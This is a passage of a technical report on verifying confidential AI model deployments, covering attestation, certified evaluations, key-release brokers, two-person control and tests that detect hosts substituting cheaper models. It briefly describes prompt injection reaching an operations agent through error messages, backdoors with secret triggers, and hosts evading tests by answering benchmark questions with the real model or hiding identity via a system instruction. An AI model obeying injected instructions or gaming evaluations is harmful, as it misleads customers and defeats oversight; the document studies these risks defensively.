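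Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, uses a stricter arrangement, described in its *Attestation architecture* (2026). The measured boot configuration contains the expected root hash, and the measured kernel contains the dm-verity code that enforces it. A successful attestation therefore shows that the machine can read only weights that match the root hash.

Tinfoil's arrangement seems better for B, which serves one model, because it blocks the wrong weights instead of reporting them afterwards. However, every new model changes the boot measurement and so requires a new assessment. Imamura's method suits a general-purpose server that loads many models, if someone checks the digest each time.

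The weights in a Tinfoil deployment can come from Hugging Face. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) packages them so that anyone starting from the same published version gets the same image and root hash. A customer can therefore calculate the reference value independently.

### Showing that a program matches its source

All of this depends on what the server program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that data owners be able to audit how a program handles their data, since otherwise they have to trust the model owner as well as the service provider. An audit usually examines source code, while the processor measures the binary, so the hospital needs evidence that the binary was built from the audited code.

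| Method | What the owner has to publish | What the hospital still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Source code and build instructions | The compiler and other build tools |
| Build by an outside service, with a public log | Source code and measurements | The build service and its tools |
| Build inside a TEE | The build program, but not the source code | The TEE hardware and the build tools |
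| Private review | Nothing | The reviewers, and a link from the code they read to the binary |

*OpenPcc* relies on a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical binary. Many builds are not reproducible because the tools insert the current time or process files in a varying order. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's VM images were not reproducible, which hindered outside review. The Trail of Bits reviewers could examine the code, but users could not confirm that the running image came from it.

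Tinfoil uses the second method. It lists the hashes of its firmware, VM image and weights in a public file on GitHub. An automated job on GitHub creates each release and its measurements, which then go into a public append-only log. If GitHub's build machines were compromised, the log would still record the bad build, but anyone could find it there later.

Owners who want to keep their source code secret can use an attestable build. As Imamura explains, the owner runs a public build program inside a TEE. The program takes the secret source, builds the binary and produces a signed report containing a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings and the measurement of the binary. From this report, an outsider can learn that the binary was built from that source without seeing either.

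Reproducible builds still have an advantage if someone finds a serious flaw in the TEE. The TEE's old reports then stop being valid, and the owner has to build again. If the new binary differs from the old one, the owner also has to redeploy it. A reproducible build produces the same binary, so the owner only has to replace the report.

None of the four methods rules out a malicious compiler that adds a backdoor to whatever it builds. A reproducible build would produce the same backdoor every time.

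### Tying a test result to a digest

A hospital may want to know how well B's model did on a test when the owner won't share the weights. If the owner only published a score, the hospital could not tell whether it came from the model in B. The owner can instead run the test inside a TEE and get a signed certificate containing the digest of the tested weights, a hash of the test questions and the score. The hospital then compares that digest with the one in B's live attestation. The weights stay secret because nobody can work out 140 GB of weights from a 32-byte digest.

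Chantasantitam and colleagues built such a system, PAL\*M, on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. To certify a test, it hashes the model, the tokenizer, the questions and the score separately, adds the GPU's attestation and has the processor sign the result. PAL\*M can also certify training, fine-tuning, quantization and individual answers. A quantization certificate links the original model's digest to the quantized model's.

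Large datasets were hard to hash because training programs read records from disk in random order, and an ordinary hash would give a different result each time. PAL\*M turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With the prime 101, for example, records that give 12, 45 and 30 have a combined value of 40 in any order. If an attacker alters a record so that it gives 46 instead of 45, the value becomes 97. PAL\*M also hashes each record's position along with its contents, so swapping two records changes the value.

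The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline already runs on a TDX machine, so the added time excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Quantization | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| MMLU test, questions in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 3% |
| MMLU test, questions on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
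| Session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations, but they calculate it as a share of the total time, including the overhead. Even by that measure, the overhead is slightly above 11% for the session and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when the questions are on disk.

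Most of the time that certification adds to answers is spent hashing the model, which takes about as long for 50 prompts as for one. Certifying a test once therefore adds little time per prompt, but certifying single answers would be practical only if the server kept the weights in protected memory and reused their hash.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The analysis assumes that the hardware works as intended and excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail and side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. An owner could also generate an answer many times and certify only the best one, so the paper suggests that verifiers issue nonces that expire or ask for certificates of whole sessions.

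Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, presented in October 2026, extends the idea to secret source code and a wider range of checks, including formal proofs and code review by AI. A public auditing program runs inside a TEE and signs the source hash, the audit settings and the result. An attestable build of the same source supplies the measurement of the finished program. The verifier checks that the audit report and the build report contain the same source hash and build settings, and that the running program has the measurement in the build report. For a language model there is nothing to build, so the weights take the place of the source code. The auditing program might measure how well the model resists prompt injection, in which an outsider's text contains instructions meant to take control of the model.

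Imamura has so far implemented only a small part of this. The prototype checks Python scripts inside an Intel SGX enclave, using a syntax check and Bandit, a program that looks for common security mistakes. Imamura reports no timings and has not tested the method on a language model. PAL\*M is stronger evidence that certified tests are practical for models, though the largest model in its experiments was about a ninth the size of B's.

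An owner can also run twenty audits and show the hospital the one that went well. Imamura recommends that the relying party specify the audit in advance, including its settings. The hospital should ask for a test that resembles its own work, since a genuine certificate may show only that the model passed an easy test.

The audited program may also load a library from the machine it runs on. That library can change without affecting the certificate, so the machine's attestation has to cover it separately. For a model, the certificate should identify the chat template, system prompt and engine settings used in the test, because B's model could score very differently under different ones. If B runs a 4-bit copy and the owner tested the 16-bit original, the digests will not match. A quantization certificate can show where the copy came from, but the owner has to test the copy itself to certify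 its score.

The certificate's reliability also depends on who runs the machine that produces it. An owner that tests the model on its own server could extract the attestation key and sign any score it liked. Imamura therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud company.

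## Controlling who can unlock, start and change the deployment

B's machine, image and weights may all match their reference values today, but someone supplied the key that decrypted the weights, and someone may be able to restart B with other software tomorrow. The model owner needs to know who these people are. So does the hospital, because anyone who can replace B's software can make it copy the prompts.

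### From a passphrase to attested release

A simple way to control who starts a server is to encrypt its disk with LUKS and give the passphrase to a few administrators. The machine then pauses early in the boot until an administrator types the passphrase at the console.

A correct passphrase shows that someone agreed to the start, but not which program displayed the prompt. That program has to be readable before the administrator enters the passphrase, so an attacker who can write to the disk can modify it to record what the administrator types. In a rented VM, the console usually runs through the host, where the cloud company's staff could also read the passphrase.

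Many operators store the password in a file or in the cloud account's settings so that the server can restart unattended. A successful start then no longer shows that a person agreed to it. Anyone who copies the password along with the disk can also start the same deployment on another machine and read its memory.

Red Hat's series of articles on confidential computing describes an arrangement that keeps LUKS but changes who can get the passphrase. The owner registers the passphrase in a database, next to the launch measurement of the approved VM. To start, a VM sends its attestation evidence and receives the passphrase only if its measurement matches.

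If the passphrase is the same string that administrators used to type, they can still unlock a copy of the disk themselves. An owner who switches to attested release should therefore choose a new random passphrase that no person has seen. The database also needs protection. Red Hat's example record stores the passphrase in readable form, so anyone who can read the record can unlock the disk.

It also matters who supplies the software that controls unlocking. On Azure's confidential VMs with AMD processors, the VM first sends hardware-signed evidence to Microsoft's attestation service. If the evidence passes, the service unlocks the secrets needed to build a virtual TPM, which the VM uses like a physical one. Red Hat notes that this first stage appears to rely on proprietary Microsoft software. An owner would therefore depend on Microsoft's code to keep Microsoft's administrators out of a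 VM.

### How the key reaches the weights

For a large model, the owner normally uses envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the 140 GB of weights, and a second key, which stays with the key broker, encrypts (or "wraps") the data key. The owner can store the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. The broker only has to handle a key of a few dozen bytes, not the weights.

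The release then works as follows, combining the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the protocol that Red Hat describes:

1. B boots and generates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. B tells the broker what kind of TEE it runs in, and the broker replies with a nonce.
3. B obtains signed evidence containing its measurements and a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key. It sends this to the broker with the public key and the wrapped data key.
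4. The broker follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, recalculates the hash and compares the measurements with the owner's policy. For B, it should also check the eight GPU reports and look up the processor on B's list.
5. The broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it with B's temporary public key and sends it back.
6. B recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

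Red Hat's example uses RSA, a widely used public-key method, for step 5. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose B's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To send the data key 4, the broker calculates 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The host carries all of B's traffic but sees only 31. B recovers the data key by calculating 31⁷ and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 4. Anyone can work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits. They also add random padding.

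The hash in step 3 prevents the host from replacing B's public key with its own. B must also verify that it is talking to the right broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the program in the TEE fails to check certificates properly, an attacker on the host could intercept and manipulate the program's exchange with the key service. A false broker could not unwrap the owner's data key, but it could send its own key. If the host also swapped the encrypted files, the approved program might then load the attacker's model. B should therefore check the weight digest even after it receives a key.

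Every cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that model weights are more likely to reach it than most data. AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in a single message, so the owner has to split B's weights into at least three parts. If the owner uses one key for many copies, a leak of that key exposes them all.

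Development creates another risk. Red Hat mentions that an owner may want looser policies that give developers extra rights during testing. These policies should never cover the production key. If the broker releases that key to a TEE in debug mode, an observer can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that someone could then probably decrypt the weights outside any TEE too. Developers can test the release procedure with a small public model instead.

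None of this would restrict who can start D's model, because anyone can download the weights without a key. D's host could still use attested release for its own secrets, such as the key that identifies its service to customers.

### Three places for the key broker

A key broker is a service that holds the key to the weights and applies a policy for its use. Anyone with permission under that policy can decrypt the weights without knowing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where the broker could run.

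| Place | Advantage | Main difficulty | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud's own key service, in the model owner's account | Often has built-in support for checking TEEs | The cloud company controls the service | The owner's cloud administrators and the cloud company |
| A machine belonging to the model owner | The policy is outside the cloud account | The owner must build the service securely and connect to it over an outside network | The administrators of that machine |
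| Inside the TEE | The key originates in the TEE and never leaves it | The key has to survive a restart | Anyone who can get bad code approved |

The first option is the most convenient, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic use it to show what can go wrong. Suppose a model owner uses Amazon's cloud and an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects them. With one edit to the key's policy, the attacker gains permission to decrypt, and the key service then accepts the attacker's decryption requests.

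The attacker has not broken a cipher, forged an attestation quote or touched B. If the hospital attested B that afternoon, every measurement would still be correct. An assessment should therefore count everyone who can change the key policy as able to read the weights. It should also count administrators who can add members to the group that edits the policy, because they can join the group themselves or add an accomplice.

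Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that running the key service on the owner's own machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong. The cloud company and anyone who steals a cloud account can't edit the policy, but the owner's staff still can, and so can an attacker who steals a staff account. The owner also has to write code that validates attestation evidence, and a mistake in that code could let a malicious program pass.

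A broker inside the TEE comes closest to RAND's SL4 requirement for keys. However, some current TEEs based on virtual machines have no persistent storage, so the key disappears when the broker stops. One solution is to keep a TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would then destroy the key, and the owner would have to encrypt the model again from another copy, which also needs protection.

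The second option looks best for B because one of B's adversaries is the cloud company's administrator, and the company has physical and network access to its own key service. In C, the owner should not run the broker on the hospital's servers unless it is inside a TEE, because a customer who controls the broker could ignore its policy.

Cloud companies are starting to offer similar separation. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI, announced in October 2026 that customers could protect stored data with keys held in their own systems, including a key service in another cloud. Keeping the key elsewhere doesn't protect the weights once a server has decrypted them, so B's owner would also need to make the key's release depend on attestation. CoreWeave says its attestation services can support this condition.

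The broker should log every decryption, wherever it runs. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline and connecting it only when an approved server needs the key. That would suit a deployment that starts once a month but not one that adds servers whenever demand rises.

The encrypted files also need some protection, because a thief can copy them now and decrypt them later if the key leaks or the cipher is broken. If the owner switches to a new key, the stolen copies still open with the old one.

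### Who can do what in deployment B

The table below shows one possible division of rights for B. It builds on NVIDIA's list of roles and adds the owner's staff, its automated services and two AI agents with credentials. "Indirect" means the holder could gain the ability by misusing another right. "Joint" means the action needs a second person.

| Person, service or agent | Read weights | Start | Change code | Change key policy | Approve reference values | Debug | Read logs |
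|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator | No | Yes, but without the key | No | No | No | No | Platform logs |
| Owner's serving engineer | No | Yes | Proposes | No | No | Test copies | Operating logs |
| Owner's release reviewer | Indirect | No | No | No | Joint | No | Build logs |
| Owner's key administrator | Indirect | No | No | Joint | No | No | Key-release logs |
| Owner's identity administrator | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
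| Build server | Indirect | No | Builds it | No | No | No | Build logs |
| Key broker | Indirect | Allows or refuses | No | No | No | No | Key-release logs |
| Serving program in B | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Writes operating logs |
| AI coding agent | No | No | Proposes | No | No | Test copies | Test logs |
| AI operations agent | No | Restarts only | No | No | No | No | Operating logs |
| Hospital staff | No | No | No | No | No | No | The hospital's own records |

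Only one row has "Yes" under "Read weights", but five others have "Indirect". The identity administrator is the easiest to overlook. This person manages accounts and passwords and has no rights over B, but could reset a colleague's password and use that colleague's rights. A release reviewer could approve a program that sends out the weights, and the build server could insert such code after the review. The owner's power to push new versions to B is a similar risk.

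NVIDIA gives the reference values, the verifier's policy and the key-release policy to a single key-release authority. It keeps this authority separate from the people who run the machines, but it lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its confidential computing does not stop.

Splitting the job between two people improves security only if every change to the policy or the reference values requires both of them. Otherwise, the key administrator could change the policy to accept any program, and the reviewer could approve a malicious one. Either person could then steal the weights alone, whereas before the split only one person could.

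The cloud administrator's right to start B could also let them run extra copies of it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a cloud's administration interfaces can typically shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service. A duplicate of B made from the approved image could pass attestation and receive the key. The weights would stay secret, but an extra copy would be running without the owner's knowledge. The broker could prevent this by limiting the number of active copies and accepting only listed processors.

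A "restarts only" role can also permit more than restarts. If the operations agent can set environment variables when it restarts B, and B neither measures nor restricts them, the agent can change what the program does, as the auditors of WhatsApp's system found. The owner should therefore test what each credential can do instead of relying on the role's name.

No one can debug the production copy. Engineers have to reproduce faults on a test copy, which takes longer and may not work for faults that appear only under real load. Engineers usually use logs instead, but logs can expose data that the TEE protects. NVIDIA expects the platform operator to keep sensitive contents out of its logs. B's owner should keep prompts out of the operating logs, since the serving engineer and the operations agent can read those logs.

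The agents need tighter limits than those listed in their rows. An operations agent reads error messages, some of which may contain text written by outsiders, including instructions meant for the agent. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, its assigned task and what has happened so far in that task. Permission for one action does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent assigned to restart a failed server could do so but could not then upload the server's logs to an outside address.

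Cloudflare wants the network and the program that passes on the agent's tool calls to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough: the agent might misread it or be persuaded to ignore it. Cloudflare also warns that when one agent calls a tool that calls another agent, the system can lose track of who made the request, so B's logs should record that person's name at every step. This is a vendor's proposal, but it addresses a weakness of ordinary role-based access, which would give the agent the same rights whatever it was trying to do.

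### Two people, limited time and emergencies

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends two-party control for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Under this control, no one has lasting access to critical production systems. Someone who needs access asks a coworker for time-limited access and gives a business reason. Anthropic was still introducing these controls when it published the recommendation, and it argued that even small AI companies could manage them.

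A rough calculation shows why the second person matters. Suppose ten people can edit B's key policy, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of turning dishonest or losing control of an account. If any of them can make the edit alone, the chance that at least one compromised person could do so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If the edit needs two of them, at least two must be compromised, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they would not be if a phishing campaign targeted the whole team or an identity administrator could reset two passwords.

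The rule counts only if the system enforces it. For B, the broker could refuse any new policy that lacks valid signatures from two people, each with a separate hardware key that the identity administrator cannot replace alone. Both people should sign the exact policy, because a reviewer who sees only a summary could approve a harmful change that was described as harmless. Approval by two AI agents should not count as approval by two people, especially if the agents run on the same model, because the same misleading text might fool both.

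Ordinary companies can do much of this. RAND recommends limiting access to weights by role and privilege. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from NIST SP 800-53 to defend against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 highly feasible routes of attack, and RAND designed them to be adopted gradually within six to 12 months.

Time limits reduce the number of people who have access at any moment. At CoreWeave, the customer approves access for support staff for a particular need, and the access ends when the work is done. In many systems, the approved person receives a signed token that gives access to the service until the token expires.

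A token with a valid signature can still be misused. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that under the new US guidance, a service should check a token's signing key, who issued it, which service it is for and whether it is still valid. In an intrusion by a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, Microsoft's systems accepted forged business tokens signed with a key meant for consumer accounts. B's broker should also reject a genuine token if it was issued for the test system.

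Emergency access is a prepared exception for times when normal approval would take too long. For example, B might fail at 3 a.m. when only one key administrator can be reached. For such cases, the owner could keep an emergency credential that alerts the whole security team when used, expires after an hour and triggers a review the next day.

This credential should bypass as few checks as possible. B's emergency procedure might let one person restart the approved image or restore an earlier version that is still on the approved list. It should not let anyone skip attestation, because an attacker could then stage an emergency to get the key.

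Unlike releasing the key, stopping B should require only one person, because a wrong decision would interrupt the hospital's service for some hours rather than risk the owner permanently losing its weights. If an interruption could endanger patients, the hospital needs a second service to fall back on.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for putting a model's release conditions in a signed file. It is for deployments like C, where the weights leave the builder's servers and the builder has no technical way to enforce its contract.

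The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the design. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software, and specifies the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and a custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The broker then follows much the same procedure as in B, with a single-use challenge and a temporary public key bound to the attestation.

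The two signatures partly protect against the policy-edit attack. If an administrator changes the conditions, the signatures become invalid and the broker should reject the altered file. The broker must also be set up in advance to apply a particular manifest. Otherwise an attacker could create a permissive manifest, sign it with their own two keys and submit it with a request. The signatures do not protect against a custodian who replaces the broker's software, so in C the custodian should be someone other than the hospital.

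In the public demonstration, the broker releases the key for the first request, which has the approved measurement, and refuses the second because its measurement is not listed in the manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out how much this demonstration differs from OPAQUE's hardware trials.

| Evidence | What ran | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
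| Public demonstration | The broker and workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation and a placeholder key | Whether hardware would protect a real key |
| 91-case test suite | The reference code, with made-up certificate roots | Whether the checks on GPU signatures work |
| OPAQUE's hardware trials | The key exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud | Whether it works on the machine a builder plans to use |
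| Two independent builds of the software kit | Identical output across 5,948 files | Whether the code has security flaws |

The 91 cases fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the behaviour of the running workload and the records of models derived from other models. The reference code passes all of them. The project tested its own code, so the result supports the claim that the logic works as written but doesn't certify products that use the specification.

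The hardware trials are better evidence, though they come from OPAQUE itself. They did not include the B200 GPUs in B or an adversary with physical access. Siddique told Help Net Security that the manifest "protects the model from the customer". For C, that claim goes beyond the evidence, because the broker would still accept a report signed with a key the customer had extracted from the processor. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

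### Withdrawing a key from a running deployment

If the owner discovers a flaw in B's serving program and removes the program's measurement from the key policy, the broker will refuse the program's next request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise start an old, vulnerable version and use its flaw to reach the decrypted weights.

The copy of B that is already running is unaffected. It received the data key when it started and the decrypted weights are in GPU memory, so it does not need to contact the broker again. Similarly, according to the US guidance on tokens, an issuer cannot always withdraw a token everywhere if services accept it without checking centrally.

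B's owner can order the cloud company to shut the machine down. In C, the hospital controls the power switch and may want to keep using the model after its licence ends, so the owner needs the program itself to stop.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires the running program to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the program must stop answering and erase its key. The owner can therefore withdraw access by refusing the next renewal. The host can block the renewal messages, but that also makes the permission lapse.

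A longer permission makes the service more reliable but gives the owner less control. If the permission lasts 24 hours and the program renews it every 12 hours, a withdrawal takes effect after 12 to 24 hours, and the service can keep running through a broker failure of just under 12 hours. If it lasts one hour and the program renews it every 30 minutes, the owner can stop the service within an hour, but a broker failure of 31 minutes could also stop it.

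A key service that is offline most of the time cannot handle frequent renewals. The owner could use two services, one that holds the key and is usually offline, and another that only signs renewals. An attacker who took over the renewal service could keep an existing deployment running but could not unlock a new one.

The time limit also depends on a clock. If the program reads the time from a host the customer controls, the customer can slow the clock and make a one-day limit last a week. The program could instead request a signed answer to a nonce from an outside time service, and stop if no answer arrives in time.

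Besides erasing the key, the program has to clear the decrypted weights from processor and GPU memory, because it can keep using them to answer. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that production memory has been wiped. The owner should test the wipe on the real hardware by letting the permission lapse and then searching the memory of a test copy for known pieces of the weights.

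All these steps are part of the serving program, so the owner has to confirm that they work before approving its measurement. If the broker releases the key to a version without a time limit, the owner cannot add one to the running copy from outside. A time limit also doesn't help if the customer has already copied the decrypted weights out of C, because the stolen copy will work without the broker's permission.

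## Comparing a deployment with its peers

D's customers can't check a weight digest or a key policy, because the hosting company gives them only the model's answers. They can still compare those answers with another copy's. B's owner, who runs many copies, can also compare their measurements.

### Measurements and outputs

Suppose B grows to 20 confidential VMs that should all run the same image and weights. The owner collects the boot measurements, weight digest, driver version and configuration hash from each one. If 19 machines match and one differs, the owner should remove that machine from service and find out why it differs. It may have missed an update, or an attacker may have changed it. This comparison is exact and needs only one report per machine.

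A few fields should differ between machines. Every GPU has its own identity, so two machines that report the same GPU are a warning sign. During a gradual update, the fleet legitimately runs two versions, so the owner has to compare machines within each version.

Comparing outputs is much less precise. The tester sends the same requests to the deployment and to a reference, such as the developer's own API or a copy the tester runs, and compares the answers. Two copies that both work correctly can still answer the same question differently, so the tester has to compare the answers statistically, often over hundreds or thousands of requests.

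| Fault | Comparing measurements across the fleet | Comparing outputs with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| One machine runs an old image | Detects it | Detects it only if the answers change |
| One machine runs altered code that copies prompts to a log | Detects it if the measurements cover that code | Misses it |
| Every machine runs a 4-bit copy of the weights | Misses it | May detect it |
| A GPU calculates wrongly | Misses it | May detect it if enough requests reach that GPU |
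| The approved build has a backdoor with a secret trigger | Misses it | Misses it unless a test prompt contains the trigger |

Agreement among most of the machines cannot replace a reference value. If an attacker took over the build server and put malicious code in the image, all 20 machines would match. If the attacker altered 11 of them, the nine intact machines would look like the faulty ones. Twenty machines that download their image from one place provide hardly more evidence about that image than one machine does. Agreement is stronger evidence when the copies have separate origins, for example when the hospital rebuilds the image from source and gets the same hash.

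### A fault that every peer shares

Output comparisons have the same weakness. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting its source. They identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested three of them.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's own API for Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly. All three resellers scored about 37%, within a percentage point of one another, and each gave the same answer as the official API on about 49.6% of the questions. Someone who compared the resellers only with each other would have found close agreement and might have trusted all three.

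A fingerprinting test, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, recognised Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. The three may also have shared a supplier, and the results don't establish the cause. Comparing the resellers with the official API revealed a fault that comparing them only with each other would have missed.

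The reference can be at fault too. During Anthropic's Thai-character bug, a tester who used the company's own API as the reference would have blamed the unaffected partner clouds. References also change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the serving configuration behind a hosted model can drift and rotate through many states while the provider considers the model unchanged. A tester should query the host and the reference in the same period instead of comparing against answers saved months ago.

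### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models and publishes their weights, so many companies host them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. The company's K2 Vendor Verifier tests tool calls, which are structured requests a model sends to have another program do something, such as search the web.

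EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a version of the test in an open-source evaluation toolkit, describes two main metrics. One is the share of tool calls whose arguments fit the format that the tool requires. The other measures whether the host's copy calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's API:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that occur where the official API also made one. Recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host reproduces. EvalScope gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for K2 Thinking.

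The spread between hosts was wide. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference.

A low score need not mean that a host is cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the official results with the published weights and vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine. In 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API made 1,286 valid tool calls and its faster "Turbo" version made 1,301, with no format errors. The first vLLM run made 218. The engineer found three causes, none of them in the weights:

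- The chat template needed an argument telling it to mark the start of the model's turn. vLLM passes on only the arguments that a template function declares, as a security measure, and this one was undeclared. Without the marker, the model often continued the user's text instead of answering.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list. The template expected plain text, so it inserted the list's programming notation into the prompt.
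- vLLM's parser rejected tool calls whose identifiers departed slightly from Kimi's format. Old identifiers in the conversation could lead the model to imitate the wrong format. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming them before the model reads them.

After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Most of the remaining errors seem to have occurred because vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer, a component of Moonshot's API that prevents the model from calling tools the current request does not offer.

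The F1 score after the fixes was 0.84, well above EvalScope's mark for K2 Thinking, but 318 of the 1,325 tool calls (24%) still failed validation. A customer whose software depends on tool calls should therefore look at both the F1 score and the validation failure rate.

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of earlier complaints about benchmark scores to misused decoding parameters, the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The new test therefore checks those settings first, and a host must pass that check before the others begin.

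| Test | What it is meant to expose | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Decoding settings that the host ignores or fails to enforce | Must pass |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in image handling, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Memory bugs and quantization damage that appear only in long answers | 98.4 |
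| Tool calls | Missed, unnecessary or malformed calls | Separate baseline |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks | Not released |

A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to test models so they can fix faults before customers notice them. Moonshot also competes with these hosts by selling its own API, so customers have a reason to rerun the public tests themselves.

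### Errors that arise by chance

Suppose a customer of D sends 4,000 requests to a reference deployment and 4,000 to D. The reference makes 20 errors and D makes 40. Before concluding that D is worse, the customer has to work out how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

The error rates are 0.5% and 1%, and the combined rate is 0.75%. The usual test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

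z = (0.010 − 0.005) / √(0.0075 × 0.9925 × (1/4,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 2.6

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. If both deployments had the same true error rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in a hundred comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that the true error rates differ, but it doesn't show why.

With 400 requests each and the same error rates as before, the reference makes two errors and D makes four. Then z is about 0.8 and p is about 0.4, so the test provides almost no evidence either way. A customer who finds no significant difference after 400 requests should not conclude that D is sound.

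Now suppose the customer tests 20 hosts and flags any with a p-value below 0.05. If all 20 are honest and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. D's p-value of 0.01 is above this threshold, so even the result from 4,000 requests is no longer significant. At the same error rates, the customer would need about 9,000 requests to each deployment for an 80% chance of a significant result.

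Retesting D alone with new requests would be cheaper. The customer would be testing one host chosen in advance, so the ordinary threshold of 0.05 would apply. The new test should also include new reference requests, because if the reference happened to make unusually few errors the first time, all 20 hosts would look worse than they are.

### Looking for a substituted model

A host saves money by running a smaller or compressed model under the advertised name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways a host could avoid getting caught: serving a quantized copy, sending only a random share of requests to the cheaper model, answering recognised benchmark questions with the real model, and withholding information that a tester needs.

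They then tried the available tests, mostly against copies with 8-bit weights.

| Test | Amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise each version's style | 10,000 training answers per version | 49–52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | 500 questions per model | Usually the right family, but under 5% success on size or quantization |
| Compare the distributions of answers | 25 prompts, each sampled repeatedly | Close to the false-alarm rate when 20% of answers came from the 8-bit copy |
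| Compare benchmark scores | Four benchmarks | Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy 77.84% |
| Turn off randomness and look for identical answers | 100 questions | No answer from the hosts matched the local copy exactly |

The style classifier fails only on this harder task. Earlier work reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart. Asking a model for its name is easy to defeat, because the host can add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA".

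*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced the distribution test, which collects many answers to the same prompts from the host and the reference and measures how often their characters or tokens match position by position. Cai and colleagues found that, for smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, even when the host used that copy for every answer.

Log-probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model, were more promising because they reveal small changes that don't show in the text. But the values varied between software versions and GPU types even when the model was the same. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which rules out models whose weights are secret, and a host can stop providing log-probabilities. In March 2025, some large providers returned them for up to 20 tokens at each position and others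 returned none.

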